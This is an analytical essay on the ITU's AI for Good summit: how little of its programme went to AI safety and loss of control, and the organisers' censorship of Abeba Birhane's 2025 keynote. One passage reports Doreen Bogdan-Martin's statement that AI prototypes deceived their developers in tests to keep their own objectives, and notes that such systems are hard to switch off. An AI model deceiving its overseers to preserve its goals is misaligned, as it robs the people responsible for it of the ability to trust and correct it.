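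It is unclear whether the summit kept a separate governance day in 2026. The ITU's June advisory doesn't mention one, but it is mainly about the Dialogue. The organisers had less reason to hold a separate day because the Dialogue was in the same building that week.

### Safety and loss of control on the stage

Safety has been in the summit's programme from the start. In 2017 the organisers promised to discuss the "safe, ethical development" of AI, and the goals for 2018 included "trusted, safe and inclusive development". In both phrases, "safe" could refer to everyday failures, such as misdiagnosing patients, rather than catastrophe. Gary Marcus also said in 2017 that strong AI, meaning AI with human-like general abilities, was further off than many believed, which would make loss of control a problem for later.

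By 2024 the summit had a public panel on AI safety, called "The critical conversation on AI safety and risk". Stuart Russell, who is known for his work on keeping advanced AI under human control, was on it, having earlier been on the panel that opened the closed morning session. The others pictured include Lane Dilg of OpenAI, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, Hakim Hacid of the Technology Innovation Institute and Amir Banifatemi, one of the organisers of the first summit. The executive summary has one sentence on the discussion, which reports that the speakers stressed the complexity and urgency of the matter. In his own summary, *Key findings on the state of global AI Governance*, Scholl (2024) wrote that the misuse of AI was keeping policymakers awake. Misuse, in which a person directs the system towards harm, is a different problem from loss of control.

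Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, also on the morning panel, argued that people could still choose their future with AI, but that to do so "we have to actually see the risk clearly", according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (2024).

For 2025 the ITU announced Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who has also warned prominently about losing control of AI, as remote speakers. The advance list shows that the organisers wanted them, which is evidence against the idea that they avoid people who raise this danger, but it doesn't prove that either spoke or show what they talked about.

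Bogdan-Martin raised loss of control herself when she opened that summit, according to the full transcript in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025). She mentioned fears of job losses and "existential threats", then said that "the biggest risk we face isn't AI eliminating the human race" but the race to put AI everywhere without understanding what that meant for people and the planet. Her examples were people who mistake a chatbot's fluent words for real meaning, become dependent on it or let it make important decisions.

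She then said that AI prototypes had deceived their developers in tests to preserve their own objectives. She called this a "chilling reminder" of the stakes "if we build systems that we can't fully control". But she said the risk that kept her up at night was that AI would leave the most vulnerable further behind. She noted that only 32 countries had the data centres needed for AI.

Bogdan-Martin gave no argument for ranking the risks in this order. One possible argument is that exclusion is already happening, while nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. Someone worried about loss of control would reply that a catastrophe could be irreversible, so even a modest probability should weigh heavily, and preparation has to come beforehand. Global Issues' *UN summit confronts AI’s dawn of wonders and warnings* (2025), a UN News report on the opening, noted that some experts expected human-level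 AI within three years. On their timetable, Marcus's 2017 reassurance would no longer be very reassuring.

The two concerns also overlap more than her contrast suggests. Companies that install systems everywhere without understanding them make it harder to switch those systems off if they turn out to be deceptive. Bogdan-Martin proposed training, inclusive governance and standards, all of which the ITU can help to provide. But reducing the chance of losing control would also take measures the ITU can't supply, such as better methods for inspecting AI models and perhaps limits on building the most powerful ones. Her ranking may partly reflect what her agency can do.

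### Neglect, or a different job?

The published timetable for the public afternoon of AI Governance Day gives a rough measure of priorities.

| Subject | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Existing national and international rules | 45 |
| Open-source and proprietary language models | 45 |
| AI safety and risk | 30 |
| How governments can balance rewards and risks | 30 |
| The UN system | 30 |
| Technical standards | 30 |
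| Findings from the morning | 20 |
| Welcome and closing | 20 |

On the policy day, the safety panel had 30 of 250 minutes, or 12 per cent. Adding the sessions on rewards and risks and on open-source models, which both touched on possible harms, raises the share to 42 per cent. But one would expect most of the summit's discussion of risk to take place on that day. The ITU's account of the 2024 summit is largely about applications, such as an exoskeleton that helped a paralysed tennis player to walk. Its chapter on challenges lists 18 questions. Some are about bias, privacy, cybersecurity and misuse, but none is about keeping control of advanced AI.

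So there is something to the charge that the summit neglects catastrophic risk in favour of applications. It has given people who worry about loss of control a place to speak, but it doesn't seem to have made the problem part of its own work, as it has with deepfakes or internet access. Frederic Werner's advice to look at useful applications more than at risks points the same way. (Catastrophic risk is not the only kind that critics find neglected: Abeba Birhane's complaints in 2025 were about harms that AI already causes.)

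The defence is that the summit's proper contribution is wide participation and standards. Member states gave the ITU a telecommunications mandate, so it would be odd to blame it for not supervising AI laboratories. Few countries build frontier models, but a catastrophe would harm every country, and the summit gives ministers from many of them a chance to question the companies and governments that build the models. If safety researchers develop reliable tests, the ITU and its partners could help turn them into standards that a small country can adopt without its own safety institute.

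This defence is convincing on binding rules but weaker on the programme. Resolution 214 doesn't require the organisers to limit the safety session to half an hour, and they could easily schedule a longer one. Participation also does less to reduce catastrophic risk if the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, stays out. In 2024 it sent an assistant secretary of commerce to explain its approach at the summit, but in 2026 it voted against the UN's scientific panel and asked member states to prohibit the ITU's work on AI governance.

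## Abeba Birhane's 2025 keynote and control over what speakers say

The organisers choose who speaks at the summit, and at least once they tried to control what a speaker said. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane says they told her on 8 July 2025, the first day of that year's summit, to change her keynote or not give it. She gave it, but with no mention of Gaza, Palestine or Israel on her slides.

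Editorial control here means the power to decide what people may say on the summit's stage. Its mildest form is selecting speakers, which every conference must do. Organisers may also review material in advance, which can be harmless, for example when they check that the slides work. It is more serious to require changes as a condition of speaking, or to withdraw an invitation because of what the speaker plans to say, and Birhane says the organisers did both.

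### Why she accepted

Birhane founded and leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and much of her research is on bias in AI systems. She once served on the UN Secretary-General's AI advisory body. Her views on "AI for good" were no secret within the UN, whose website carries her slides for a March 2024 talk, Birhane's *AI For Good* (2024), subtitled "Let Them Eat LLMs?" (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.)

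Birhane told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, in Goudarzi's *AI for good, with caveats* (2025), that the organisers had invited her every year to a "fireside chat", an informal conversation on stage, and that she had always declined. In 2025 they offered her a keynote, which she took as a sign that they wanted to hear from critics.

### The morning of 8 July

The account of that morning is Birhane's own. She gave it in a blog post, *AI for Good [Appearance?]* (Birhane, 2025), in the Bulletin interview, and later that year on the podcast *Computer Says Maybe*.

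She had sent the organisers an abstract more than a month before the summit and her slides a week before. In the abstract, which appears on Digital Watch, she argues that the systems in "AI for social good" projects don't live up to the claims made for them, encode Eurocentrism and injustice, and depend on extractive and "borderline illegal" practices. The ITU published the abstract's opening lines in its online programme. She names no country or war in these criticisms, so the organisers may have learned about the Gaza material only from the slides.

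Early on 8 July they emailed Birhane to come and rehearse. She arrived just after eight, and they praised her work at such length that she asked what was wrong. They said she could not go on stage with those slides and had to either turn the keynote into a fireside chat without visuals or change it heavily. This was two hours before the talk, scheduled for 10:45, according to the blog post, and about two and a half hours before it according to the podcast.

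For the next hour they went through the slides one by one. Birhane removed anything that mentioned Gaza, Palestine or Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She also removed a slide linking Meta to illegal torrenting of data, a detail that is in the interview but not the blog post.

Birhane refused to remove a slide that said "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. According to the interview, the organisers wanted her to remove it or add hundreds of other logos, so that it would not incriminate those five companies. When she would do neither, they told her to withdraw. About ten minutes later, shortly before she was due on stage, they changed their minds. She suspects this was because another speaker who was there had suggested that she talk to The New York Times.

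On the podcast she added that three men had gone through the slides with her and warned her not to say the deleted words aloud. She described one as the ITU's "deputy secretary" but didn't name him, and the ITU has several deputies, so the description isn't enough to identify him. She named Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, as a witness. Whittaker was there because she was speaking next.

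Birhane's account is fairly strong evidence of what happened, although it comes from one person. The main events are the same in each version. She went public within two days and also spoke to the news site Geneva Solutions, whose report Jefford's *Daily Brief* (2025) summarises. She posted both sets of slides, so anyone can compare them. Her account is weaker evidence of why the organisers acted as they did, because she could only report what they told her.

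### What changed

| Content | Original slides, by Birhane's account | Slides shown on stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza, Palestine and Israel | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| "Genocide" | Used | Changed to "war crimes" |
| Meta and torrenting | One slide | Removed |
| "No AI for War Crimes", with five logos | One slide | Kept |

Most of the slides Birhane presented are about other topics, such as biased data and AI tools that perform badly, and she does not report that anyone objected to those slides.

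The organisers kept Israel out of the talk but largely failed to shield technology companies from criticism. In Digital Watch's transcript of the talk, Birhane never says "Gaza", "Palestine", "Israel" or "genocide". But she names Microsoft and Google, accuses them of working with governments that enable war crimes, and calls on the UN to end its partnerships with such companies.

Her main argument was that AI cannot solve problems that are social and political at root. She said that trying to do so with current systems is like "building with rotting wood and expecting a palace". Her best example was Smart Check, an algorithm that Amsterdam built to assess eligibility for welfare. The city had to halt the project even though it used only 15 criteria, left out names, ages, nationalities and area codes, and invited outsiders to criticise the design. She also described an audit in which language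 models judged the same sentence "intelligent" in standard English and "lazy" in another dialect. Cleaning the training data can make things worse, because filters meant to remove toxic text also remove a disproportionate amount of writing by racial and sexual minorities.

These examples support a narrower conclusion than the one she drew. Amsterdam's failure shows that careful design may not be enough when an algorithm judges who deserves welfare, but it provides little evidence about using AI to translate a flood warning. Birhane seems to accept some of this, since she told the Bulletin that small systems built for a particular purpose "might serve some good".

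Birhane ended by proposing that governments regulate cloud computing as a dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military uses) and that the summit stop measuring its success by attendance and famous guests. She called it "a good start" that the organisers had let her speak.

Birhane says the video the organisers posted is missing the first five or six minutes of her talk, and that they gave no reason. The transcript is consistent with this, as it begins in the middle of her argument and covers about fourteen and a half minutes of a twenty-minute slot. Judging by the order of her slides, the missing part dealt with the UN's development goals and with studies of AI tools that perform worse than claimed. The passages about companies and war crimes, which anyone trying to avoid embarrassment would have had more reason to cut, are all still there. A technical fault therefore seems likelier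 than deliberate removal, unless she departed from her slides at the start.

### The ITU's reply

In a short published reply, the ITU told Coda Story, which ran a condensed version of the blog post, that speakers were free to give their "personal viewpoints" on what technology does in society. Coda Story noted that the ITU did not deny demanding cuts.

At most, this answers Birhane's general charge that the summit silences critics. It does not address the deleted words, the Meta slide, the logos, the brief withdrawal, the late timing or the missing minutes of video. On the podcast Birhane said the ITU had "confirmed" the story to journalists, but Coda Story's account supports only the weaker claim that the ITU didn't deny it. She told Coda Story that nobody from the ITU or the summit had contacted her or apologised.

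A UN agency could have made a better case. Israel is one of the ITU's member states, and a 2025 ITU presentation describes the agency's mission as offering a "neutral, global platform" on AI. Its officials knew how sensitive the subject was. The United States had objected to explicit mentions of Israel's role in a 2024 resolution on Gaza's internet access, and the ITU's council passed it only after removing them all, The Intercept (2024) reported. A case accusing Israel of genocide was still before the International Court of Justice. The ITU could also have said that accusing five companies by name at its own event was unfair or legally risky. The suggestion to add hundreds of logos points to a worry of that kind.

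The ITU does not seem to have said any of this publicly, and the case has weaknesses. Unlike a council resolution, which governments adopt in the ITU's name, a guest's talk expresses her own views, and a moderator could have said so in one sentence. If the ITU had legal worries, it had good reason to call Birhane a week earlier, when she sent the slides. Neutrality between states also doesn't explain the objections to the Meta slide or the logos.

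Birhane says the organisers were protecting the technology companies that sponsor the summit. At least two of the five companies on the disputed slide, Microsoft and Amazon, sponsored it that year. But pleasing sponsors would not by itself explain why the organisers objected to the word "Palestine", so they were probably worried about governments as well as companies. There is no evidence that a sponsor or a government asked them to step in.

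They may also have expected trouble. The week before the summit, AI scholars and human rights advocates were collecting signatures for an open letter, *No AI for Atrocity Crimes; No Safe Space for Complicit Tech Companies*, which urged the UN to stop legitimizing the industry.

Birhane called what happened censorship, and the word is reasonable. The organisers were acting for a public body, and they made her delete political content before they would let her speak.

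### Does industry dominate the stage?

More broadly, Birhane argues that the summit serves technology companies. She cites a count of the 82 people listed for the 2025 summit's main stage, called the centre stage. Of these, 37 (45 per cent) came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society organisations.

She does not classify the remaining 37 in her text, as many as came from industry. Many were probably officials. The ITU's advisory for that year lists Bogdan-Martin and the president of Estonia among the featured speakers. Others may have been moderators or people from foundations.

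Industry was the largest group that Birhane identified, but not a majority. On the podcast she said that about half of the speakers came "from big tech, from industry", which conflates the two, since start-ups are part of industry but not Big Tech. Her figures are stronger evidence that academia and civil society were underrepresented. Companies had more than four times as many speakers as those two groups combined, at an event meant to serve the public. But the two groups are so small that classifying a few speakers differently would noticeably change their share. For example, the ITU listed Birhane under the Mozilla Foundation, not her university, and Whittaker runs a technology organisation but is a well-known critic of the industry.

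A count of employers also can't show what people said. The session after Birhane's, in the slot she says was Whittaker's, was about the "true cost" of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. The count doesn't show how long each person spoke, who proposed them or whom the organisers turned down, either. Establishing that companies shaped the programme would require evidence such as correspondence between sponsors and staff, or records showing that sponsors' speakers got slots that others with similar proposals did not. The count does make it plausible that the companies' idea of "good" got more time than anyone else's.

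The civil society groups that asked for seats on the Global Commission made a related complaint in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026). They write that international bodies too often ask civil society to comment after the priorities have been set. But they are much friendlier to the ITU than Birhane is, and praise its record of including different groups.

### After the keynote

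Mozilla invited Birhane to give the full talk at its festival, MozFest, later in 2025. She said afterwards that she "felt like myself" there.

In February 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published *AI for Good*, an edited interview with Birhane, ahead of the AI summit in India. Birhane (2026) argues for abandoning the term "AI for good". Ending hunger or violence against women takes political will, she says, and companies use the label to deflect criticism. She wants governments to demand sound evidence of AI's benefits before they adopt it, and to support small community projects that make no grand claims. That demand for evidence applies to the ITU, which advertised its 2026 summit as a showcase of how AI "is already improving" health care, education and food security.

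The ITU did not take up Birhane's call to end partnerships with the companies she had named. Bogdan-Martin said in her July 2026 keynote that the ITU was working with Google to train thousands of students and teachers. It is unclear whether the organisers have changed their rules for speakers or now choose critics differently. Birhane told the Bulletin that she did not expect another invitation.

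The subject came up on stage again on 8 July 2026, a year to the day after Birhane's keynote, when pro-Palestinian activists interrupted a speech by Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer. They were protesting against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Amazon and Google provide cloud services to the Israeli government and military. Common Dreams, a progressive news site sympathetic to the protesters, reported that security staff removed one man by force and that he said they had put him in a chokehold. *Protesters Target Amazon Over AI Support for Israeli Military Operations* (OECD, 2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also records the protest. The case differed from Birhane's because the organisers had not invited the activists to speak, and most conferences would remove people who took over a stage.

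No other dispute between the organisers and an invited speaker seems to be on record. That is only weak evidence that Birhane's case was unique, because if another speaker had quietly agreed to change some slides, there would be no record of it.
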